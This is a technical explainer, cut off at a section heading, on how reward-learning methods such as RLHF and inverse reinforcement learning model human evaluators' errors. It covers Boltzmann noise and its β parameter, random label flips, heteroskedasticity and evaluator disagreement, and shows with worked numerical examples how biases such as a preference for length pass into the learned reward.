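# Scalar Noise and Structured Error in Models of Human Evaluators

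## How rewards are learned from human choices

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpful answers or considerate driving. People say which of two answers they prefer, or drive a car themselves, and a program fits a numerical score to what they do. The people who provide the choices, ratings or demonstrations are the evaluators, and the fitted score is the learned reward. Developers then train a system to score as highly as it can.

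Fitting a reward to human choices requires an assumption about how those choices relate to what evaluators really prefer, since people misread, tire and misclick. The usual assumption is a scalar noise model, in which people pick the better option more often the larger its advantage. A single number sets how much more often, and it represents all of these errors together. Real evaluators also err in patterned ways, such as favouring long answers. Whether these patterned errors matter depends on how the fitting procedure handles them and how later training uses the fitted score.

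### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked two chatbots whether they knew who the South African president was. Google's Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

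The label records only which answer was preferred, not the reason. Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so accuracy can explain the choice, but the preferred answer was also longer and more cautious, and the label is consistent with those explanations too.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects a large number of such labels. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and optimize the language model against the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has swapped for a small component that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. For each label, the fitting procedure tries to make this loss small:

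loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that early in training the Zuma answer scores 0.2 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.7. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a person picks Ramaphosa, and the loss is 0.47. Widening the gap to 2 raises the probability to 88% and cuts the loss to 0.13. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores changes neither, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

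For the last step, the language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Pushed too far, this produces text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

average reward − λ × (KL divergence from the starting model).

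The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets how strongly the optimized model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. In the exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out (with τ for λ), each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimized model prefers the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at λ = 0.1, and errors in the reward are exponentiated in the same way.

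Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses this solution to train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It keeps the same assumption about how people choose. Lambert points out that RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is still the dominant method for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, where most of the available evidence is human judgment.

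### Learning from demonstrations

A driver's behaviour is also evidence of what the driver values. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for good behaviour given a reward.

The setting needs some vocabulary. At each moment the world is in a state (the positions and speeds of the cars), the person takes an action (brake, steer), the action earns some reward, and the world moves to a new state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The long-run value of an action, Q, then obeys the Bellman equation:

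Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (expected Q of the best action in the next state).

To infer a reward, a program takes a candidate reward, computes Q for it, and calculates how probable the observed actions would be for someone who mostly picks actions with high Q. It then gives more weight to candidates that make those actions more probable. This method assumes more about the evaluator than a comparison of two short texts does. A demonstrator who looks only three steps ahead, or who misjudges how the car responds, acts on a different Q from the one the program computed, even when the candidate reward matches the demonstrator's exactly.

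In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan uses one formula for many kinds of human input, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × Q). The set of alternatives depends on the kind of input. A demonstrated action is compared with every other action the person could have taken, a preferred option with the rejected one, and a shove to a robot's arm with letting the robot carry on. On this view, RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning are closely related. Lambert agrees that the high-level problem is the same, though researchers often treat the two as separate areas because their methods differ so much in practice.

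### Where the choice rule comes from

The exponential formula can be derived from a model of how people choose, and the derivation shows what a user of the formula is assuming. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the starting idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people choose by a random utility. Each option j has a true value R(j), but the person perceives R(j) plus a random error and takes whichever option looks best. The person therefore chooses option A over option B when B's error minus A's error is less than R(A) − R(B).

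Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. That works for two options, but with more than two it leaves no convenient formula. The alternative is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side. (McFadden calls it Weibull, as do the lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* below.) Write 1/β for the scale of the errors and measure everything in units of that scale. The derivation then takes two facts, both of which *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) sets out:

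- The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is again Gumbel. If the rivals of option j have centres βR(k), the best-looking rival has its centre at log Σ exp(βR(k)), with the sum running over the rivals.
- The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of the same scale follows the logistic curve σ.

Option j wins when it beats the best-looking rival, which happens with probability σ(βR(j) − log Σ exp(βR(k))). Written out, that is

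P(j) = exp(βR(j)) / Σ exp(βR(k)), now with the sum over all the options, j included.

This is the Boltzmann model, and an evaluator who follows it is Boltzmann-rational. When the rationality parameter, β, is 0, the person chooses at random. As β approaches infinity, the person always picks the best option. β is an inverse measure of noise. By the variance formula in the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β.

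With only two options on the table, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B))).

That is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 in a slightly different form, where each item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Setting p = exp(βR) turns one form into the other. The RLHF loss above uses the same model with β fixed at 1, so the scale of the reward plays the role of β. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard reward-model training in these terms, as maximum likelihood under a random utility model with Gumbel noise.

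For a true reward gap of 1, the model gives these figures:

| β | Chance of picking the better option | Odds | Standard deviation of the error on each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.43 |

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived an equivalent choice rule without mentioning random errors. He started from an axiom about choice probabilities and showed that each option must have a positive value v, with P(j) = v(j) / Σ v(k). Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) show in *LESS is More* that Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model when v is an exponential function of reward. Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits three people with connecting the two derivations. Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with people maximizing a utility, Marley showed that Gumbel errors produce the formula, and McFadden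 showed in 1974 that the formula requires Gumbel errors.

Under Luce's axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Boltzmann model satisfies it because the odds of A over B are exp(β(R(A) − R(B))), which doesn't depend on any third option. If β = 1 and the reward gap is 1, A gets 73% of choices and B gets 27%. Adding an option C exactly as good as B changes the shares to 58%, 21% and 21%, but the odds of A over B are still 2.7 to 1. People break the rule when options resemble each other, and McFadden already had a standard counterexample with a pony and two nearly identical bicycles. According to Decision Science News, Luce never offered the axiom as the correct theory of choice, and deliberately left out similarity and context to keep it simple enough to test.

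So the main argument for the formula is convenience. Train attributes its popularity to its closed form and the ease of interpreting it. These are good reasons to start with the formula, but they provide little evidence about whether chatbot raters have Gumbel-shaped errors. It is also unclear what the noise represents. McFadden notes that one person who draws a fresh utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but different utilities, each making one choice. A low β fitted to pooled labels may therefore reflect careless evaluators or careful ones who disagree.

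### Noise that averages out and error that does not

Under scalar noise, evaluators choose the better option more than half the time at any β above zero, so a developer can compensate for the noise by buying more labels. At β = 0.5, evaluators choose the worse of two answers 38% of the time when the answers' rewards differ by 1, but a thousand independent labels on the same pair would leave practically no doubt about which answer is better.

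A structured error is a departure from true preference that depends predictably on the options, the context or the person. Extra labels do not wash it out. Four kinds recur in the literature:

- Myopia: someone takes the pleasant option now and pays for it later, against their own long-run preference.
- Length bias: of two equally good answers, the evaluator picks the longer.
- Anchoring: the evaluator rates an answer 8 after seeing a rating of 9 on the screen, and would have rated it 6 after seeing a 3.
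- Context effects: the evaluator prefers A to B, then switches to B once a slightly worse copy of B appears beside them.

No value of β reproduces these patterns, because β only scales the difference in true value between answers. When two answers are equally good, that difference is zero, and the Boltzmann model splits them 50–50 at every β, even if one is much longer. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman similarly criticize inverse reinforcement learning for allowing only random errors around the best action. Their example is a person who smokes every day and regrets it. A program that allows only random error will infer that this person has a strong, stable preference for smoking.

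Some cases are hard to classify as either scalar noise or structured error. Liu and colleagues observe that the same annotator may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. If β is lower for mathematics than for cooking, most choices will still favor the better answer in each pair, but a model fitted with one shared β will underestimate the difference in quality between good and bad mathematics answers.

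### What it means to distort a reward

Researchers measure the damage from a wrong model of the evaluator in at least four ways, usually in simulations where they set the true reward and can compare results with it.

Parameter error is the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. If the true reward gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, and the fit returns 2 and 0.4, brevity is off by 0.6. The weights can be compared only after fixing the free constant, and often the scale, because choices don't determine them. A ranking measure counts the pairs of options that the learned reward puts in the wrong order, regardless of how far apart their rewards are. When the method returns a probability distribution over candidate rewards, log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true reward, so a probability of 60% gives a loss of about 0.5 and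 1% gives about 4.6. Regret is the amount of true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose ten answers have true rewards from 1 to 10, and the optimized system always gives the answer with the highest learned reward. If the learned reward ranks the best answer first and the other nine in reverse order, it gets 36 of the 45 pairs wrong but has zero regret. If it instead ranks the worst answer first and the other nine in the correct order, it gets only 9 pairs wrong but has a regret of 9, the largest possible. Log loss can mislead in the same way. A method that puts 1% probability on the true reward and 99% on a nearly identical reward with the same top answer has a log loss of 4.6 but no regret. A method that puts 40% on the true reward and 60% on a reward with a disastrous top answer has a log loss of only 0.9.

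Regret comes closest to what the people who use the finished system would care about. It is also the hardest to determine, because it depends on the optimization as well as on the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving λ. An error on an answer that the starting model almost never gives may cause almost no regret or nearly the maximum. Suppose the starting model gives some worthless answer once in a million tries, and the learned reward for it is 3 points higher than for each of the others, which are equally good. The optimized model gives that answer about twice in 100,000 tries with λ = 1, and about three times in four with λ = 0.2.

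## Fitting one noise parameter and knowing its limits

The Boltzmann model has one free parameter, β, which sets how reliably evaluators pick the better option. A wrong β does little damage when the data is one large pool of comparisons with equally reliable labels. It does more damage when feedback is scarce or comes in several forms. No single β is right when reliability varies within the data.

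### Three ways to set β

The simplest option is to leave β at 1. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), most earlier work either did this, often by omitting β from the formula, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

A developer can also fit β jointly with the reward. This requires fixing the reward's scale, for example by giving its weight vector a length of 1. Suppose a fit with β = 1 gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 4. That vector has length 5, so the fit is equivalent to one with β = 5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8.

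The third way is calibration, in which the developer tells people what to value, collects their choices, and finds the β that makes those choices most probable. If the options in every pair differ in reward by 1 and people pick the better one 80 times out of 100, the estimate is ln(80/20) = 1.39. The developer then uses that β on feedback about an unknown reward. Only calibration measures β separately from the reward, but it assumes that people are as reliable when they follow someone else's scoring rule as when they judge for themselves. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be difficult in many settings.

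### Why comparisons cannot separate β from the reward's scale

In the Bradley–Terry model, β and the reward gap enter only as a product. People choose the better option 88% of the time whether β is 1 and the gap is 2 or β is 2 and the gap is 1, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* notes that, for choices among many options, data likewise identify only the products of the scale and the weights, so modellers usually set the scale to 1. It adds that the scale still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model.

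In RLHF, a reward model fitted with β = 1 learns βR instead of R. This keeps the ranking but has the same effect on the optimization step as dividing λ by β. Suppose one reward model is fitted to labels from careful evaluators (β = 2) and another to labels from careless ones (β = 0.5). For a pair with a true gap of 1, the learned gaps are 2 and 0.5. If λ = 0.5 and the starting model is indifferent, the optimized model favours the better answer by 55 to 1 with the careful evaluators' reward and by 2.7 to 1 with the careless evaluators' reward. Cutting λ to 0.125 for the careless evaluators' reward removes the difference. A developer who tunes λ by checking the results will therefore correct for a wrong global β without needing to know the true value.

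Similarly, for demonstrations, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to any error in β, but not to any error in the discount factor.

More data can compensate for a surprising amount of noise when the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend from the noiseless experiment persisted, but the fit was looser, and the paper's theory predicts the trend only at larger numbers of comparisons.

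### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when there is little data and the reward has a fixed size, so the fit cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. Their simulated robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid with four tile colours and a goal in one corner. The unknown reward gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a vector of length 1. The program kept a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards.

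It learned from three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers the robot. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In an emergency stop, or e-stop, the person looks at the robot's planned route and chooses where it should halt. Ghosal and colleagues compared three methods:

- Default set β to 1.
- Fitted estimated β from four known calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each.
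- Oracle used the evaluator's true β or, for biased evaluators, a perfect model of the bias.

Each method then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The score was regret, scaled so that 0 matches behaviour under the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour.

When the simulated evaluators were Boltzmann-rational but noisier than β = 1, Fitted had much lower regret than Default and nearly matched Oracle on all three kinds of feedback. The calibrated β was off by about 0.05 on average. When evaluators were more reliable than β = 1, so that Default underestimated them, all three methods had similar regret, even though Default's reward values were further from the true ones.

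Three propositions offer an explanation. The third, which is the easiest to illustrate, is that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the program considers only two equally likely rewards, one on which A beats B by 1 and one on which B beats A by 1. A is truly better, but the person picks B by mistake. The true reward then keeps a probability of 38% if the assumed β is 0.5, but only 0.7% if it is 5. Five comparisons may not correct this, because a person whose real β is 0.5 has about a 28% chance of picking the worse option in at least three of the five.

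The second proposition is that a higher assumed β makes the program more confident. At β = 0, the program learns nothing from a choice. As β grows, it comes closer to ruling out every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best available.

The first is meant to show that underestimating β is safe. It claims that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. This is too strong. Suppose one candidate reward puts A ahead of B by 0.5 and another puts A ahead by 1. Someone who chooses perfectly picks A under both, yet at β = 1 that choice has a 62% probability under the first reward and 73% under the second. If the first reward is the true one, it is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. However, a perfect choice between two options always has at least a 50% probability under the true reward, so assuming a low β never makes that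 choice strong evidence against the true reward. In this example, both candidates also lead to the same behaviour.

Underestimating β can still cause problems when the program chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops. A program that assumed a β of 1 for all three underrated comparisons and chose worse questions. Even when every kind of feedback had the same β, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. A very noisy demonstrator may choose any of many options that reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two informative ones.

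### Fitting β to biased evaluators

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated evaluators with three planning biases: myopia (giving too little weight to later rewards), extremal bias (giving too much weight to the most intense moments) and optimism (overestimating the chance of good outcomes). No value of β describes such evaluators exactly. For demonstrations, fitting β still lowered regret under myopia and extremal bias, but not under optimism. When they combined myopia and extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 for Default, 0.11 for Fitted and 0.05 for Oracle, with standard errors of about 0.1. In other cases, a large gap between Fitted and Oracle often remained.

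Fitting β helped substantially with myopic comparisons but made little difference with myopic e-stops. With comparisons, though, even Oracle recovered the reward well only over a narrower range of discount factors.

Part of the reason is that a β calibrated on some rewards must also fit others. Under myopia, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever the true reward was. Under optimism it varied more, so a β fitted to the calibration rewards could be wrong for a new one. At extreme levels of optimism or pessimism, no combination of β and reward reproduced the behaviour well.

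A close fit does not guarantee success either. With a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann model matched the myopic demonstrator's behaviour almost perfectly, and the best β hardly varied. Fitted still did worse than Oracle, because nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well. A developer who checks only how well the model predicts choices would miss this failure.

In a small test with real people, seven users each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstration interface was deliberately hard to use. It ran at six steps per second, and the robot kept sliding in its last direction if the user pressed nothing. The researchers fitted β on four of a user's rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

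Fitting β improved on β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which users answered almost perfectly. The tests appear to treat the 35 trials as independent although they came from seven people, which would make the p-values too small. The study is decent evidence that β should differ between an awkward steering task and an easy comparison, but weak evidence about any particular human bias, since much of the error came from the interface.

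### Labels flipped at random

Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes disappear as the reward gap grows. Misclicks don't: someone who hits the wrong button does so even when one answer is obviously better. The usual model gives each label a fixed chance ε of flipping. If p is the chance that A would win without flips, A wins in the data either because it won and the label survived or because it lost and the label flipped:

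p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With ε = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82. A Bradley–Terry fit converts each probability back into a gap by taking ln(p/(1 − p)), so flips shrink the gaps:

| True gap (β = 1) | Chance the better answer wins | After 10% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |

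As long as ε is below one half, p′ is above 50% exactly when p is, so each pair keeps its order. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, but large gaps shrink proportionally more because no gap can end up above 2.20. A lower β would shrink all gaps by the same factor, so it can't reproduce this pattern.

Uneven shrinkage can change the ranking when evaluators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose answer X is better than Z by 5, Y is better than M by 2, and M is better than Z by 2, and evaluators compare only these three pairs. Measured from Z, X's true reward is 5 and Y's is 4. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks the gap of 5 to 2.14 and each gap of 2 to 1.42, which puts Y at 2.83. The learned reward now ranks Y above X, and collecting more labels on the same pairs will not fix this. A direct comparison of X and Y would help.

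Real flip rates are hard to measure. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the error-detection tool Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% were a uniform flip rate, SHP's labels would be nearly random. More likely, the flagged samples include hard cases and honest disagreement as well as misclicks. They also score each answer separately rather than in pairs, so a good answer that lost to a better one might look mislabelled. Pan and colleagues argue that real noise depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

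### Noise that varies from item to item

When evaluators are less reliable on mathematics than on cooking, fitting a shared β can misrank answers. Suppose accuracy and tone each have a true weight of 1, with β = 0.5 for mathematics and β = 2 for cooking. In the data, mathematics answers differ only in accuracy and cooking answers only in tone. A fit with a shared β of 1 gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and tone a weight of 2. If one answer beats another by 2 on accuracy and loses by 1 on tone, its true reward is higher by 1, but its learned reward is lower by 1.

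Economists and political scientists call unequal noise heteroskedasticity. In *Difficult Choices*, Keele and Park (2006) point out that in ordinary linear regression it leaves the estimated weights unbiased and makes only their standard errors wrong. In discrete choice models it biases the weights themselves, even with unlimited data, a result they attribute to a 1985 paper by Yatchew and Griliches. This happens because only the ratio of each weight to the size of the noise can be estimated from choices. If the noise differs between observations, a single set of weights has to average over different ratios. *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016) describes a related result by Yatchew and Griliches that leaving out a factor that influences choices gives the wrong weight on the remaining factor, even if the two are uncorrelated.

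A heteroskedastic probit model, which uses normally distributed errors, lets the noise vary by dividing the value gap by exp(zγ), where z describes the observation and γ determines how z affects the noise. But the choice probabilities would be the same if the noise were constant and the value gap itself equaled that quotient. Keele and Park conclude that yes-or-no data cannot distinguish the two interpretations. For example, if people choose almost at random between two mathematics answers, they may find the answers hard to judge or care little about the difference.

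The model is also less reliable than its output suggests. Keele and Park simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, with every variable correctly specified. The true sampling error was 16% to 27% larger than the reported one, and nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. With four ordered response categories instead of two, the intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, which is a reason to ask evaluators how much better an answer is as well as which one they prefer.

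Graded answers help only under certain conditions, which Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out for a model with a separate noise scale q for each prompt. Without strength ratings, multiplying a prompt's rewards and its q by the same factor changes nothing observable. Now suppose that the developer converts each strength rating into a known margin in reward units, and that the model's score for a comparison is (reward gap − margin)/q. Take three answers and treat the scores as known. Add the scores for A over B and B over C, then subtract the score for A over C. The reward gaps cancel and leave

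(margin AC − margin AB − margin BC)/q.

If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/q, which determines q. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, it equals zero for every q, so q cannot be identified. Their theorem generalizes this by showing that the scores determine q only if the margins cannot all be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the answers.

A developer can learn even less than this, because real data contain labels and ratings, not the scores. Most prompts in the training data also have only one pair of answers, which can't identify q whatever the margins are. Methods that adjust β for each label or prompt therefore have to borrow information from other prompts. Khorasani and colleagues do this, and they caution that their fitted scale may reflect other errors as well as annotators' uncertainty.

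### Disagreement that looks like noise

If evaluators want different things, pooling their labels produces inconsistencies that a Boltzmann fit treats as carelessness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an evaluator's identity.

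They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of value from each of the 80% of users who are well off and gives 10 units to each of the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 units per user. However, 80% of comparison labels favor leaving the grant out, so the learned reward is 1.39 lower for a response that mentions it than for one that doesn't. A single careless evaluator who mildly disliked the mention would produce the same labels.

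With more than two options, the result isn't simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count: the average probability that an option beats the others. Suppose evaluators value three answers like this:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of evaluators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
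| 40% of evaluators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A wins 60% of the votes against each of B and C, and has by far the highest average value. But B beats C every time, so B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, and the learned reward ranks B first. Without C in the dataset, A would come first. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because if the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

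The same theorem shows that random label flips preserve the ranking when evaluators compare all pairs equally often, because the flips change every option's Borda count by the same increasing formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the variation around each option's average is independent and identically distributed across options, under a mild further condition. The two rankings can differ when one option divides people more than the others do, as the grant does. No algorithm can always recover the average-value ranking from comparisons alone, because a label does not record how much the evaluator cared.

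HH-RLHF provides a real case of hidden context because evaluators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In a test on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, though the latter was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model could make these errors even if the evaluators labeled carefully, because its training data didn't show which question each evaluator had answered.

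A reward model can instead learn a spread of values for each answer. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, a drop that revealed the hidden context without anyone labelling it.

Pairwise data can make disagreement between groups look like noise. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because both groups rank B second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when annotators differ, pairwise preferences cannot identify the underlying annotator types, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

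### Noise added to the wrong quantity

A constant β can also mislead when the thing to learn is a parameter inside the value function, such as a person's aversion to risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, use a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, against $5 for sure. A standard formula gives an amount of money m the utility m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω = 1, where ω measures risk aversion. People with ω below 0.19 prefer the gamble and people above it prefer the sure $5. A more risk-averse person should therefore be less likely to gamble, but with β = 1 the Boltzmann model gives these probabilities:

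| Risk aversion ω | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1.15 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 3 | −0.43 | 39% |

Once ω rises above about 0.75, the model predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more often. Raising ω compresses the utilities of all the payoffs, so the gap between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same size, and choices drift back toward 50–50. A person who gambles 25% of the time could therefore have an ω of 0.5 or 1.15. Changing β to another fixed value alters the percentages but not the turning point. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that when a model adds independent, identically distributed noise to utility, this reversal eventually appears for every pair of gambles in which one is clearly riskier, under the two most common utility formulas.

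Their alternative puts the noise on ω. On each choice, the person draws a value of ω near a personal average and takes the option that is better at that value. The person gambles when the drawn ω is below 0.19, so the chance of gambling falls steadily as the average rises. On data from a Danish experiment with 253 subjects, the usual model gave an estimated ω of 0.66 and the alternative gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, so the usual model understated caution most for the most cautious people. For impatience, estimated from the same experiment, the two models nearly agreed, at 0.27 and 0.26. The same reversal can occur there in theory, but mostly at levels of impatience far beyond those of real people.

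## How a systematic error passes into the learned reward

Random label flips at a rate below 50% and a wrong β change the size of the learned reward gap between two answers, but the better answer still gets the higher reward if evaluators compare the two directly. A cue bias, which adds value for a surface feature such as length, can give the worse answer the higher reward. Comparisons alone can't distinguish the bias from the true reward, so the learned reward is the sum of the two.

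### Reward plus bias

Suppose that evaluators choose by true reward plus a bonus b for each unit of some cue c. With β = 1, their choices follow

P(A over B) = σ([R(A) + b·c(A)] − [R(B) + b·c(B)]).

This is a Bradley–Terry model with R + b·c in place of R. If the reward model is flexible enough to represent that sum, and the compared pairs link all the answers, a fit on unlimited data recovers R + b·c up to an additive constant. The fitted model then predicts evaluators' choices as well as any model could, so a check on held-out labels will not reveal the bias. People who truly valued the cue at b per unit would produce the same labels.

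A long answer might be 300 tokens longer than a short one (a token is a word or part of a word) and truly worse by 0.5. If evaluators add 0.2 for every 100 tokens, the long answer gets a bonus of 0.6, and the learned reward favours it by 0.1. Evaluators then pick it 52.5% of the time instead of 37.8%. At this rate, 250 tokens of padding offset a true deficit of 0.5.

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would leave the gap at about −0.30, which still has the right sign. The flips change 200 labels in every 1,000, but in both directions. More labels move to the long answer than away from it, because more of them favored the short answer to begin with, and the long answer ends up with about 43% of the labels. The length bias changes only 147 labels in 1,000 but distorts the gap more, because it moves them all in the same direction.

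When evaluators are biased, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favour the wrong answer, in this case the long one. The probability is 69% with 101 labels of the pair, 94% with 1,001, and practically 100% with 10,001. If the evaluators have no bias but 20% of labels are flipped at random, the probability is 7% with 101 labels and practically zero with 1,001.

Pan and colleagues reach a compatible result for reward models trained on a separate rating of each answer. They show that the expected training loss is a weighted average of the loss against the true label and the loss against wrong labels, where the weight on wrong labels is the chance of an error on that input. A reward model can therefore learn the wrong ranking wherever errors outnumber correct labels, even if the dataset's overall error rate is low. In the length example, 52.5% of the labels on the pair favour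 the worse answer.

A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) has the same structure in more dimensions. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased labeller uses the true weights plus a bias vector of length μ. Scalar noise shortens the learned weight vector, whereas the bias changes its direction. The true weight vector is typically about 4.5 in length. If the bias is perpendicular to it, simple geometry implies that the biased labeller's reward ranks 7% of random pairs wrongly at μ = 1 and 25% at μ = 4.5, however many labels are collected.

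### When the reward model cannot see the cue

A reward model that has the whole answer as input can detect the answer's length, but not which answer was on the left of the evaluator's screen or how tired the evaluator was. The effect of factors missing from the input depends on whether they are correlated with anything in it.

A bias that is unrelated to the answers themselves acts as noise. Suppose evaluators add 0.6 to whichever answer is on the left, and the developer assigns sides at random. The long answer from the example then wins 52.5% of the time on the left and 25% on the right, or 38.7% overall. The learned reward gap is −0.46, close to the true gap of −0.5.

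If the hidden cue is correlated with a visible feature, the bias becomes part of that feature's learned value. For example, if a simple reward model counts headings but not tokens, and each extra heading in its training answers comes with 100 extra tokens on average, the model overvalues each heading by about 0.2. The remaining variation in length acts as noise. If its standard deviation is 200 tokens, it shrinks the learned gaps by only about 3%.

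The error now falls on different answers. Evaluators would be indifferent between two equally good answers of the same length, one with three headings and one with none, but the learned reward favours the one with headings by almost 0.6. Evaluators would also give a bonus to a long answer without headings, which the learned reward doesn't. Removing length from a reward model's input therefore doesn't remove length bias from the learned reward. Training against this reward would also teach a language model to add headings whether or not the answer is long, so the correlation between headings and length that produced the error may not hold in the answers the trained model writes.

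### Biases that only some evaluators share

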